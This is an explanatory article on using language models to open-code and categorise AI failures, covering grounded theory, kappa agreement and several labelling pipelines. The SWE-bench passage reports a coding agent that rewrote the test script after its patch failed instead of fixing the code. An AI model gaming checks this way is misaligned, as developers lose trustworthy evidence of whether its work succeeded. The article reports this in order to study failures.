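# Using language models to label failures in error analysis, and how reliable the labels are

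## What open coding of failures is, and how people do it by hand

Error analysis means reading the cases where a system failed, working out what went wrong in each, and sorting the causes into categories that can be counted. Developers who build products on language models use it to decide what to fix first, and researchers use it to find out why systems with similar scores fail in different ways. The central step is open coding, in which the reader labels what went wrong in each case in their own words, without a fixed list. Sociologists used open coding for decades before anyone applied it to AI systems. Many teams now have a language model do the reading and labeling, and the manual procedure is the standard for judging its labels.

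A good example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI coding tools made up of 500 reported issues from real Python projects. A tool receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch, and the project's tests determine whether it counts as a solution. In one issue from Django, a framework for building websites, password-reset tokens stayed valid after a user changed their email address. The tool's patch read the address from a field named "email", but Django projects may give that field another name, so a correct fix has to look up the name first. The benchmark recorded a failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, went through the tools' logs and labelled this failure "specific case overfitting", because the patch fitted little beyond the reporter's example.

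In another Django case, the tool's first patch failed the tests, and the tool then rewrote the test script instead of debugging the code. Liu and colleagues labelled that "validation retreat". Each of these is a failure case, a recorded instance of a wrong or unwanted result together with its input, its output and any log or reference answer. Both count the same in the score, but a developer who has the labels can see that banning test edits might help with the second and would do nothing for the first.

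Tools with similar total scores can fail in different ways. Liu and colleagues compared three tools that ran on the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stood near the top of the public leaderboard in early 2025. The tools solved 53.0%, 50.8% and 49.0% of the issues. One of them, Agentless, works through a fixed sequence of stages, and 51.3% of its failed issues contained an error in locating the faulty code. The other two are agents, which means the model chooses each action as it goes. Roughly half of their failed issues contained an error in testing and revising the patch, a stage that Agentless does not have. The share of failures that fall in a category is its prevalence, which is usually what people want from error analysis. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) notes that a score of 75% does not show whether the remaining quarter of cases fail at random or systematically, recoverably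 or catastrophically.

### Where the terms come from

Open coding is part of grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* in 1967. They wanted researchers to build explanations from observations instead of starting with a hypothesis and testing it. *Grounded Theory Research* (Corbin and Strauss, 1990) later explained the coding steps with examples from the study of illness. In one, a patient tells an interviewer about spreading activities over the morning and resting between shaving and bathing, and the researcher labels this "pacing". The researcher compares each later incident with the first and uses the same label only if the two are alike. This constant comparison keeps the label's meaning consistent across cases.

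The researcher then groups the labels into categories. "Pacing", "self-medicating" and "watching one's diet" look different, but all three are things patients do to keep an illness under control, so Corbin and Strauss put them under "self strategies for controlling illness". They warn that grouping labels under a heading is not enough to make a category, a point error analysts tend to overlook. The researcher still has to establish when people use such strategies, how, and with what consequences. Corbin and Strauss called this work of relating a category to its conditions and effects axial coding. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, use the term more narrowly to mean grouping similar failures into a taxonomy and counting the failures in each group. This narrower sense is the usual one in work on AI failures and the one meant from here on. Glaser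 rejected the 1990 version of grounded theory as a remodelled method, according to *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology*, so the term "grounded theory" alone doesn't specify exactly what a paper's coders did.

The meaning of saturation, the rule for when to stop, has changed in a similar way. For Glaser and Strauss, a category was saturated when further data no longer helped the researcher develop its properties, and they expected the researcher to seek out the most varied data possible first. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) found four distinct meanings in later use. Of these, error analysis has mostly adopted one that is simpler than the original, in which the researcher stops when new cases add no new categories.

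### The procedure

The work begins with a sample. Husain and Shankar, who teach error analysis to developers, suggest roughly 100 varied traces. A trace is the full record of one run, including all its intermediate steps. A team without users can generate synthetic traces. Strick van Linschoten (2025), in *Error analysis to find failure modes*, took notes on their course and reports that the figure of 100 is a starting point and wasn't derived from anything. Liu and colleagues instead drew 150 issues at random from the 329 on which at least one of their tools had failed. They report a 5% margin of error, but the standard formula gives closer to 6 points for a sample of that size.

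A sample picked for variety turns up more kinds of failure, but its counts describe only the sample. Corbin and Strauss sampled for concepts and did not aim to generalise to a population. They thought that a researcher who simply counts may miss something new. Anyone who wants to report that a third of all failures have a certain cause needs a random sample.

Next the coder reads each case and writes a diagnosis, a free-text explanation of what went wrong, before settling on a label. An early mistake often causes several later ones, so Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note the first failure in a trace and move on. Practice differs on how deep the diagnosis should go. According to Strick van Linschoten's notes, developers should record the behaviour they observe and leave root causes alone. Liu and colleagues asked their annotators for the failure mode, the step at which the critical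 failure emerged, its underlying cause and its visible effects. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of systems in which several models share a task, experts named the agent chiefly responsible, the decisive step and the reason in plain language. Anyone with the log can check a behaviour such as "edited the test", but a cause such as "flawed reasoning" has to be inferred. Two teams that diagnose to different depths will get different counts from the same cases.

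Coders then group their notes into categories. In the pilot stage of the study by Liu and colleagues, two doctoral students independently read 50 traces from one tool, OpenHands, and each proposed tentative categories. They then met, merged overlapping categories and tightened unclear definitions. This produced a codebook, a list of categories with their definitions and the rules for telling them apart. It had nine preliminary categories and took about 100 person-hours. Definitions commonly shift during this process because coders understand their material better after fifty cases than after five. Strick van Linschoten counts that as a good sign, and advises coders to keep alternating between writing notes and grouping them until they stop learning anything new about the failures. Strick van Linschoten also recommends yes-or-no categories, since the grades on a five-point scale are hard to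 define.

Teams add a second coder to catch what the first one misread. Liu and colleagues expanded their team to four annotators and assigned each of the 150 cases to two of them. The two worked independently on a web page that showed the tool's reasoning, its action and the feedback it received in each round. Annotators could flag a case that the codebook did not cover and propose a change to the codebook. When two annotators disagreed, they first tried to resolve it themselves. Fewer than 8% of cases went to a group discussion, where a senior researcher made the final decision.

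In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three experts reduced the work by dividing the logs among themselves. They discussed the cases they were unsure about until they agreed, then each checked another's annotations. This method is weakest when an expert is confident but wrong, because the only person likely to catch the mistake has already seen that expert's answer. For product teams, Husain and Shankar recommend a single domain expert whose judgement is final (a "benevolent dictator"). This is quick and consistent, but with only one labeller there is no way to measure disagreement.

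Coders also have to decide when to stop adding categories. Liu and colleagues needed no categories beyond their refined codebook for the 150 cases and took this as saturation for their sample. Saunders and colleagues point out that saturation follows directly from the coder's own decisions, so it isn't independent evidence that those decisions were good. A coder who uses broad categories will soon stop finding cases that need new ones. The annotators in Liu and colleagues' study also had the list of categories in front of them as they read, which makes it easier to fit an awkward case into an existing category than to create a new one.

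### How far two coders agree

Agreement between coders is much easier to measure when they apply a finished codebook than when they do open coding. Suppose one coder writes "hard-codes the email field" for the Django case above and another writes "fix too narrow". Before anyone can compute agreement, someone has to judge whether the two phrases mean the same thing, and that judgment is itself coding. When both coders choose from the same list, comparing their labels doesn't require that judgment.

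The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree. The chance term pₑ is the agreement one would expect if each coder kept to their own overall proportions but assigned the categories without regard to the case. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Take 50 failure cases and two categories, an error in locating the fault and an error in repairing it:

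| | Coder B: location | Coder B: repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: location | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Coder A: repair | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| Total | 22 | 28 | 50 |

The coders agree on 18 + 22 = 40 of the 50 cases, so pₒ is 0.80. Coder A chose "location" for 48% of the cases and coder B for 44%, so the probability that both would choose it by chance is 0.48 × 0.44 ≈ 0.21. For "repair", the probability is 0.52 × 0.56 ≈ 0.29. Adding the two gives a pₑ of about 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

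Kappa depends heavily on how common the categories are. Suppose the coders again agree on 40 of 50 cases, but now they both choose a common category in 38 cases and a rare one in 2, with the 10 disagreements split evenly in each direction. Raw agreement is still 80%, but kappa drops to 0.17. Since a few kinds of failure often account for most cases, a low kappa may reflect uneven category sizes as well as careless coders. Researchers' verbal grades for kappa, such as "substantial" for anything above 0.6, are a convention without evidence behind it. The formula also assumes that each case gets exactly one category. If coders can choose several, as they could in the study by Liu and colleagues, analysts have to reframe the question first, for instance as a yes or no for each category.

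Liu and colleagues report pairwise kappas between 0.72 and 0.77 for the failure modes and for the step at which the decisive failure emerged. Agreement was higher for the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the best-known hand-built list of this kind, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Six expert annotators applied grounded theory to 200 conversation traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from seven systems in which several language models work together. They ended up with 14 failure modes in three categories. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high, though 15 traces is a small sample.

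Other people using categories from MAST have agreed less. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced the taxonomy to its four most prevalent patterns and trained annotators on worked examples. Three of them then labelled the cases independently and reached 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two coders. Agreement was lower despite the shorter list, perhaps partly because this figure is for the primary category, which the annotators had to choose even where several applied.

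All these figures come from annotators who already had a codebook. The figures are evidence that trained people can apply a codebook in much the same way, but they don't show whether a second team would have written the same codebook from the same raw cases.

### What it costs

The second stage of the study by Liu and colleagues took about 620 person-hours, or a little over four per case. Strick van Linschoten reports that a developer can get through 100 traces in about an hour, or 36 seconds each. The study took so much longer per case because two people followed a long agent log step by step, documented causes and then negotiated, while the developer writes a quick note on each trace.

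Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) say in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* that human analysis of agent logs is so expensive because trajectories can run to hundreds of steps. Their collection holds more than 7,500 trajectories. At four hours each, coding them by hand would take about 30,000 person-hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work for one person. They used language models to do the coding. Husain and Shankar also let an agent help, but only after a person has annotated at least 30 traces unaided.

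## How a model turns a failed case into a label

Language models can label failures cheaply. Lu and colleagues paid less than four cents per agent log, and usually less than one, for open coding with OpenAI's hosted models. In most designs, the model reads the failure case and writes a diagnosis, then shortens the diagnosis to a label of a few words. The wording of the prompts affects how many labels each case gets, what kind of cause they name and whether a reader can trace them back to the log. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes its prompts in full, so readers can follow a single case through the procedure.

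### The failures in the main example

The systems that failed in this study were automatic evaluators, which score the reasoning that a language model often writes out before it solves a programming task. Li and colleagues ran three of them, ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE, on 732 pieces of reasoning that experts had marked as correct or incorrect. They counted a score as high if it was at or above the midpoint of the evaluator's range, and as low otherwise. A high score for incorrect reasoning was a "missed error", and a low score for correct reasoning was a "false alarm". The three evaluators produced 2,196 scores, including 709 missed errors and 360 false alarms, so almost half of the scores (1,069) conflicted with the experts' judgments.

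In one of these cases, the task was to write a Python function called `_reset_logging`, described only by the word "Reset". Python's logging module records messages from a running program. The model DeepSeek-R1 planned ten steps, and the second was to call `logging.shutdown()`. The later steps removed the old message handlers and restored the default settings. Li and colleagues explain that this reasoning is incorrect because, according to Python's documentation, `logging.shutdown()` should be called only when a program exits. The program should not use the logging system after that call, so the call is unsuitable for a reset.

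CaSE judges whether each step is relevant and coherent, using only the task and the steps before it, and it gave the reasoning 3 out of 3. SocREval, which has a model write its own answer before grading the reasoning, gave it 4 out of 5. Both scores count as missed errors. ReCEval uses a small language model to check whether each step follows from the others. Its score was about 0.50, just under the midpoint, which counts as a correct rejection, but the score was low because ReCEval found a contradiction between two steps that do not contradict each other. The team analysed only mismatches, so they did not pass this mistake to the model that wrote the diagnoses. The ten steps therefore produced two failure cases, one for CaSE and one for SocREval.

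### The diagnosis prompt

Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write a diagnosis for each mismatch. They gave it a description of the evaluator's method, the programming task, the reasoning, the final code and the evaluator's execution log, which contains its intermediate scores and judgements. They also gave it the outcome of each case. For a missed error, the input included the evaluator's high score and the fact that the reasoning was incorrect, with a human label of 0.

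The team told GPT-5.2 not to judge whether the reasoning was correct, because the experts had already settled that. This instruction kept the diagnosis on the evaluator's mistake. Without it, the model might have regraded the code or disputed the experts' verdicts. But it also left GPT-5.2 no way to report cases where the experts were wrong.

For each missed error, GPT-5.2 had to find the component of the evaluator that produced the wrong signal, explain why it failed on this input, and name the capability the evaluator lacked. For false alarms, Li and colleagues replaced the last task with identifying which features of the correct reasoning had confused the evaluator. This difference probably affects the labels, with missed errors tending to get labels of the form "cannot do X" and false alarms tending to get labels about the input.

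The prompt for missed errors also lists examples of possible causes, such as a faulty judgement about whether one step follows from another, or a flaw in the reference answer that the evaluator wrote for itself. Only SocREval writes such an answer, and "self-generated reference bias" later became one of the paper's five categories. The category may well be right, since SocREval does work that way, but the idea was in GPT-5.2's prompt before the model read any cases, so this was not pure open coding.

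Li and colleagues passed on the experts' verdict but not their reasons. In the logging case, GPT-5.2 therefore had to work out what was wrong with the ten steps. The misuse of `logging.shutdown()` is a good candidate. But the one-word task description also leaves open what "reset" should cover, and the plan relies on two of the module's private locking functions, which outside code is not supposed to call. A diagnosis based on either of these would also have sounded reasonable. The published account of the case doesn't settle which problem the experts had in mind, because Li and colleagues based their case studies partly on the model-written diagnoses.

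### From the diagnosis to the labels

GPT-5.2 wrote the labels in a separate call. Li and colleagues gave it the evaluator's name, the type of mismatch with a short description, and the diagnosis, but this time left out the task, the reasoning, the code and the log. They asked for two to four labels of two to five words each, taken directly from the diagnosis and describing limitations in how the evaluator assesses reasoning about code. They also banned "overly generic labels that could apply to any evaluation error". A label like `inaccurate_scoring` would break that rule because it is true of every mismatch in the study.

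An invented example shows what the step does to the logging case. Suppose the diagnosis for CaSE read as follows:

CaSE accepted step 2 because shutting down the logging system seems to fit the goal of resetting it. It compared the step only with the task and the previous step, and could not check what the Python documentation allows.

For CaSE, GPT-5.2 might then return `no_documentation_lookup` and `accepts_locally_plausible_steps`. The labels for SocREval would differ because it compared the reasoning with its own answer. They might include `trusts_own_reference_answer`. These labels are also illustrations. Li and colleagues put the real case in a category for evaluators that do not check claims against outside evidence, which fits the CaSE labels well.

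A label of this kind leaves out most of the case's details. `no_documentation_lookup` doesn't mention Python, logging or step 2, so it can match labels from other cases. GPT-5.2 wrote two to four labels per case, for a total of between 2,138 and 4,276. Nobody could group that many labels if each one described a single function.

Asking for several labels is useful when a failure has several causes. CaSE could fail because it both lacks access to documentation and judges each step too narrowly, and a single label would leave out one of these causes. But GPT-5.2 must give at least two labels even when a failure has only one cause, so it has to split that cause into two phrases or add a weaker one. Both labels count in the later totals. Because each failure has more than one label, the category shares can add up to more than 100%.

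### Three other designs

**ErrorMap.** *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that explains wrong answers on benchmarks and applies it to 83 models and 35 datasets. The analyst model is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three answers from other models that the benchmark marked correct. It first works out what a correct solution needs, then records whether the wrong answer meets each requirement, with a supporting quotation. Finally, it identifies the first major error, summarises it in a few sentences and gives it a short title, which serves as the label.

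The other models' answers help most when the reference is only a number or a letter, because they show the steps leading to it. But Li and colleagues' study shows that a model can reach a correct result through faulty reasoning, so the steps in an answer that the benchmark accepts are not always reliable.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose the first major error because an early mistake tends to make the later steps wrong too. Husain and Shankar give similar advice to people who label by hand. An example published by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues shows how hard the rule is to apply. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was asked to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c for which a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The solutions are the three orderings of 1, 10 and 10. The model found all three but put only (1, 10, 10) in its final answer.

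The analyst model labelled this "Incomplete solution set". It had also flagged an earlier gap, where Gemini checked a = 12, 11 and 10 but not 9. That gap did no harm, because a = 9 gives no solutions. The word "major" let the analyst model skip it and label the error that lost the point. In practice, applying a rule about the first error can mean judging which error is most important.

The label "Incomplete solution set" is also ambiguous. A developer could easily take it to mean that Gemini failed to find the other triples, and might work on its search when the fault lay in how it reported the result. The detailed check makes the difference clear, but only the label goes on to the stage that builds categories.

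In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) wanted to automate error analysis for systems that generate text, such as translators and question-answering tools. They give a model the question, the reference answer, the system's answer and a short note on how the metric works. For systems that look things up before answering, they also include five retrieved documents. The model has to explain why the metric rejected the answer by naming the one most important, specific and clearly visible issue. It writes a detailed analysis, then a summary of one or two sentences.

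In the next call, the model receives only the summary and decides whether an existing issue type fits. If none does, the model writes a new label and a short description in another call. Chirkova and colleagues ask for a fine-grained label but forbid names, dates and other details specific to one case.

When the model assigns one issue to each case, the counts add up to the number of failures, which makes the report easy to read. But if a case has two real causes, the model has to pick the more important one, and the other isn't counted. Chirkova and colleagues told their human annotators to skip cases with several issues, to avoid ambiguity. Their comparison with human answers therefore provides little evidence of how well a model picks the most important issue.

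**AutoTraceGT**, Lu and colleagues' pipeline, differs most from the others because its open-coding step does not look for the cause of a failure. The model reads a log in chunks of 50 messages and carries a short memo from one chunk to the next. It divides the log into episodes, starting a new one where the quality of the behaviour changes. For each episode, it records the step numbers, a verbatim quotation of at most three lines, a label of two to five words and a memo on why the label fits. It also lists the steps it skipped.

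Lu and colleagues tell the model to name the kind of behaviour it sees. It may speculate about why the behaviour happened only in the memo. They count "requests directory listing repeatedly" as a bad label, since it only describes the action, and "re-examines same ground without advancing" as a good one. They also ban technical terms such as "hallucination" and "context window", and any label that someone could have written before reading the log. These rules are meant to stop the model from bringing in what it already knows about AI failures.

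The model codes both successful and failed runs, and is instructed to label the process rather than the final status. The pipeline adds each run's outcome later, when another model groups the labels, so Lu and colleagues can compare behaviours across outcomes. In a set of web-browsing runs, clicking a visible button was associated with success, while clicking and then closing the task without checking the result was associated with failure. Someone who read only the failed runs would see many clicks and might blame the failures on them.

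The drawback is that no single label explains a given failure. A run may have a dozen labels, and a developer has to use the comparison or read the log to learn why it failed. A pattern that is associated with failure may also be a symptom rather than a cause. For example, an agent that keeps repeating an action could be stuck because of a mistake it made much earlier.

| Design | What the model looks for | Labels per case | Quoted evidence | What the model sees when it writes the label |
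|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Limitations that caused the misjudgement | 2 to 4 | Not required | The diagnosis |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | First major error | 1 | A quotation for each requirement | The whole case |
| Chirkova and colleagues | Most important issue | 1 | Not required | A summary of one or two sentences and the existing issue types |
| Lu and colleagues | Each distinct episode of behaviour | As many as the log needs | A verbatim quotation for each label | The current chunk of the log |

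Quotations make labels much easier to check, because a program can search the log for the quoted words and a person can go straight to the right step. But an accurate quotation may still not support the label, and models do not always quote when told to. In the example with the cubes, the analyst model filled some of the evidence fields with its own description of what Gemini had done. In another published example, on a history question, it put quotation marks around "directly addresses" where the answer had "directly addressing". The meaning is the same, but an exact search would not find the phrase.

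### Causes the record does not show

Li et al. and Chirkova et al. both tell the model that the case failed and require it to say why. Neither prompt offers "no cause found" as an answer, so a model that finds nothing wrong must still give an explanation, and language models can usually produce a plausible one.

A case may reach the model without a cause it could find, for several reasons. The verdict on whether the reasoning was correct may be mistaken, though this was probably rare in the two datasets that Li and colleagues annotated themselves, where three experts working independently reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 and 0.95 on that question. The cut-off between high and low scores may also have created the failure. SocREval's scores run from 1 to 5, and an undecided 3 counts as high. If the reasoning was incorrect, GPT-5.2 would read that the evaluator had given the reasoning a high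 score and look for the component responsible.

The cause of a failure may also lie outside the record. In one of Chirkova and colleagues' cases, the system stopped too early because it had hit its limit on output length. The annotator recognised this. GPT-4o wrote that the answer gave an incomplete overview compared with the reference, which is true but describes only the symptom. A developer could fix the problem by raising the limit, but wouldn't learn that from GPT-4o's explanation.

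The label sometimes depends on what the reference answer includes. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o answered that Tasmar is a brand name for tolcapone and described its use. The reference answer listed tolcapone and thirteen inactive ingredients, such as lactose and iron oxide, and the analyst model labeled the failure "Omission of Required Ingredient List". The user had not explicitly asked for inactive ingredients. Another reader could attribute the failure to a vague question, or to a reference answer with more detail than most people would want.

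Chirkova and colleagues tried to allow for such cases by telling the model that the problem could lie in any part of the system, including the question, but it still tended to attribute the failure to the answer. In a biomedical case, the annotator saw that the question had two reasonable readings and that the system and the reference had each answered a different one. GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B both reported only that the answer lacked the term "Leishmania species", which the metric was searching for. Chirkova and colleagues say this kind of oversimplification is common, especially when the real issue is unexpected. For a pizza-ordering dataset, they also told the model to assume that the reference answers were correct, which ruled out reference errors as an explanation.

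The clearest mistake in their examples concerns a question about Instagram whose reference answer was Cristiano Ronaldo's name in Russian. The system gave the name in English, and the answer failed because the metric looked for the exact Russian text and did not find it. Although this cause was visible in the record, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B both said the answer had failed because it contained extra information. That explanation sounds right but is impossible, since adding words to an answer can't remove a phrase from it.

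These examples show that models give wrong causes with confidence, but not how often a model invents a cause when there is none. A direct test would be to tell a model that some sound answers had failed and count how often it invents a cause. None of the four papers reports such a test. Chirkova and colleagues' comparison with human annotators can't measure this either, because the annotators skipped cases in which the reference answer looked wrong.

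Ashury-Tahan and colleagues let their analyst model leave the final fields blank if it finds no error. They set a strict standard for success so as not to miss real errors, and they expect the analysis to filter out most of the acceptable answers that this standard marks as failures. But the model still begins by reading that someone has labelled the response incorrect, and in the Tasmar case it found a fault that depends entirely on the reference. AutoTraceGT puts less pressure on the model to find a fault, since the model isn't given a failure to explain in the open-coding step. However, a log can still show how the run ended, which may affect how the model interprets the earlier steps.

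### Mistakes that pass from the diagnosis to the label

In Li and colleagues' labelling call, GPT-5.2 bases its labels on the diagnosis alone. If the diagnosis is wrong, the labels will be wrong too, but they will look just as good. Suppose GPT-5.2 had wrongly diagnosed the fault in the logging case as the vague task description. It might then have produced `ignores_task_ambiguity`, which meets every rule in the prompt because it is short, specific and follows directly from the diagnosis. Someone would have to check the ten steps and the Python documentation to see that the label doesn't describe the real fault.

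Chirkova and colleagues' design has the same gap. In the calls that sort and name issues, they tell the model it has already read the questions and answers, but give it only the earlier explanation and the list of issue types. In the Instagram case, the false explanation could lead to a label such as "Superfluous Information" (an invented example). A developer who trusted that label would shorten the answers, and the metric would keep rejecting English names.

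A better labelling call can do little to correct wrong diagnoses. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 90% of diagnoses are right and that the call labels 95% of those correctly. Then about 86% of cases get a right label (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855). A perfect labelling call would raise that only to 90%, because its input doesn't include the failed case, so it can't correct the diagnosis. Since Li and colleagues ask for at least two labels per case, each wrong diagnosis can add two to four wrong labels to the counts.

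Shortening a diagnosis to a label also removes signs of doubt. A five-word label has no room for the "probably" or the two competing explanations that a diagnosis can include. The ban on generic labels adds to this, because it pushes the model towards a definite phrase even when the diagnosis was tentative. Two cases can then get the same label even though GPT-5.2 gave a confident diagnosis for one and a tentative diagnosis for the other.

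Separate calls do keep the labelling prompt short, even when the log is very long, and they save the diagnosis, so a person can see where a strange label came from. ErrorMap and AutoTraceGT write the label while the case is still in view, so the model can at least detect a contradiction, though it doesn't always do so. In the example with the cubes, ErrorMap's analyst model recorded that Gemini had mentioned all three triples, then wrote in its summary a few lines later that Gemini had ignored two of them.

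## How labels are merged into categories and counted

Open coding produces a long list of short phrases, many of which describe the same cause in different words. Li and colleagues had at least 2,138 labels for 1,069 failure cases. Someone has to decide which labels belong together before the causes can be counted. Language models can do this in several ways, which differ in how much the model sees at once and whether it can change a category later. They also differ in whether a case can belong to more than one category, which affects how to read the percentages.

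### Grouping labels by similarity

Li and colleagues first used an embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, to turn each label into a vector (a long list of numbers). Labels with similar meanings get vectors that are close together, even if they share no words. For example, `no_documentation_lookup` and `missing_api_verification` would probably be close. A clustering program then grouped nearby labels into what Li and colleagues call preclusters. They do not report which clustering algorithm they used or how many preclusters it produced.

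GPT-5.2 then grouped the preclusters into categories. It received each precluster's name, size and frequency, and the kinds of programming task it came from, but not the failure cases or the diagnoses. Li and colleagues instructed it to make the categories mutually exclusive and to place every precluster in exactly one, with no "other" category. If GPT-5.2 could construct a mismatch that fitted two categories equally well, it had to merge them or redraw the boundary. It also had to write a boundary rule for each category and explain why each pair of categories did not overlap.

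This produced five categories of evaluator failure:

| Category | What the evaluator does wrong | ReCEval / SocREval / CaSE | Missed errors / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-ungrounded assessment | Does not check claims against documentation, project code or the task specification | 14.4% / 41.6% / 44.0% | 85.4% / 14.6% |
| Ambiguity assessment deficit | Cannot tell whether a task is ambiguous or whether the reasoning deals with the ambiguity | 30.2% / 36.5% / 33.3% | 77.4% / 22.6% |
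| Score aggregation failure | Combines the scores for single steps into an unreliable total | 70.5% / – / 29.5% | 24.7% / 75.3% |
| Self-generated reference bias | Compares the reasoning with an answer that the evaluator wrote itself | – / 100% / – | 97.3% / 2.7% |
| Code-unaware assessment | Misreads statements about code | 100% / – / – | 9.0% / 91.0% |

These percentages describe the make-up of each category, not how common it is. Missed errors make up 66% of all the cases in the study, so a category unrelated to the type of error would contain about 66% missed errors. Among cases with an ambiguity deficit, the share is 77.4%, which is not far above that. The 9.0% for code-unaware assessment is much further from 66% and therefore more informative.

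Li and colleagues write that the five categories cover all the mismatches, but the consolidation prompt guaranteed this by requiring GPT-5.2 to place every precluster in a category. They also told GPT-5.2 not to base categories on the names of the evaluators, but two of the five occur with only one evaluator each, because only SocREval writes its own reference answer and only ReCEval relies on a small language model trained on ordinary prose. The prevalence of these two categories therefore depends on which evaluators the team chose to study. Adding a fourth evaluator that makes neither mistake would have lowered both shares without any change in SocREval or ReCEval.

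### When a case belongs to several categories

Li and colleagues describe the finished categories as non-exclusive, although the prompt asked for exclusive ones. Each label belongs to one category, through its precluster, but a failure case has two to four labels and so can fall into more than one category.

One of Li and colleagues' cases shows how a single mismatch can count in several categories. The task was to write a function that returns the names of "silenced" arguments, but it did not explain the word. The reasoning treated an argument as silenced if its value is False, which is unreliable because False may simply be the default. SocREval gave the reasoning 5 out of 5 because its own answer relied on the same assumption, and Li and colleagues use the case to illustrate self-generated reference bias. But SocREval also missed the ambiguity in the task and did not check the project's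 code to find out what "silenced" meant. If GPT-5.2 wrote a label for each of these problems, the case would count in three categories. The instruction on exclusivity should have ruled out such a mismatch, since it fits all three about equally well.

When categories overlap, a category's share depends on what is counted. For example, if 60 of 100 cases belong to the evidence category, 45 to ambiguity and 35 to aggregation, there are 140 assignments. The evidence category then contains 60% of the cases but receives only 43% of the assignments (60 / 140). Li and colleagues divide by the number of cases, which usually gives the figure developers want. Counting labels gives a third figure, because a case with two similar labels counts twice in the same category.

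These figures don't measure how many failures a repair would remove. If 25 of the 60 evidence cases also belong to another category, giving the evaluator access to documentation might fully resolve only the other 35.

### Building a list first and sorting the labels into it

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues avoid overlapping counts by giving each failure one label and each label one category. Their tool, ErrorMap, builds the list of categories before it assigns anything, using a method that Wan and colleagues published in 2024:

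1. The analyst model reads a first batch of up to 500 different labels, with the number of times each occurs. It writes a list of at most 25 categories, each with a short name and description.
2. It reads another batch, rates the current list from 0 to 100, and suggests edits. It can add, remove, merge or reword categories, or leave the list as it is. This step repeats until it has gone through the batches.
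3. It reviews the final list without any new labels, checking for overlaps and vague names.
4. In a separate step, it reads the labels in groups of 50 and assigns each to the category that fits best.

ErrorMap can then repeat the procedure within each category to produce subcategories, for up to three levels in total. In one published example, a model counted the regions between planes using a formula that did not apply to the planes in the question. ErrorMap filed this under "Computation Error", then "Formula Misapplication Error", then "Spatial Geometry Error".

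Revising the list in batches lets the analyst model repair early mistakes, for example by merging two categories that turn out to be the same, before any counting starts. The last step is the weak point because the model sees only the labels. Gemini's answer to the problem with the three cubes, for instance, was labeled "Incomplete solution set". That label alone doesn't show whether the case belongs under "Missing Required Element", "Incomplete Reasoning" or "Counting/Enumeration Error", whose description includes omitting cases.

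ErrorMap also allows catch-all categories. The prompts for building the category list ban vague names such as "Other" and "Miscellaneous" but allow "Hard to Analyze" for unclear errors. The prompt for assigning labels also allows "Other".

### How ErrorAtlas got its 17 categories

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used this procedure to build ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of error categories for comparing models across many kinds of task. They used 35 datasets covering general reasoning, medicine, tables, programming and software tool use. For each combination of model and dataset, they randomly sampled about 10% of the failures, for a total of 7,049 cases. The analysis took about 7,200 calls to the analyst model, gpt-oss-120b, and three hours.

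The published list has 17 categories. The most common are "Missing Required Element" (15.6%), "Specification Misinterpretation" (11.5%), "Logical Reasoning Error" (9.1%), "Incorrect Identification" (9.0%) and "Computation Error" (8.5%). Since each failure has one category, the shares add up to 100%, including 0.8% for "Other" and 0.16% for "Hard to Analyze". Elsewhere in the paper, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give different figures, with 1 case in "Other" and 48 in "Hard to Analyze". They count 295 cases, or about 4%, in these two categories and some rare or uninformative ones that they dropped from the list.

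The ranking depends on the mix of datasets. On three difficult question sets, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, logical reasoning errors account for 35% of failures and missing elements for only 8%. The ranking also depends on the sampling rule, because taking 10% of the failures from each combination gives more weight to large datasets and to models that fail often. The 15.6% figure for missing elements therefore describes only this pool of failures, and a team with a different product should expect a different figure.

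### Placing one case at a time

Chirkova and colleagues build the list of issue types and count the failures in a single pass. Each time the model matches a failure to an existing type, the program adds one to that type's count. The first failure always creates a new type, and each new type starts with a count of one.

Each decision is small, but the model never revises an earlier one. It can't merge two types that turn out to be the same, split one that has grown too broad, or move a case when a better type appears later. The order of the cases can therefore affect the list of types.

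To test the method, the team had a person group the cases in each of 12 datasets and compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index. This measure ignores the names of the groups and looks at pairs of cases. For each pair, it asks whether the two cases are in the same group in both groupings, and then corrects for chance in much the same way as kappa:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs of cases that are together in both groupings. E is the number expected by chance if the cases were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes. E equals the number of pairs together in one grouping times the number together in the other, divided by the number of all possible pairs. M is the average of the two groupings' pair counts, which is the value S would reach if the groupings were identical. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected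 by chance.

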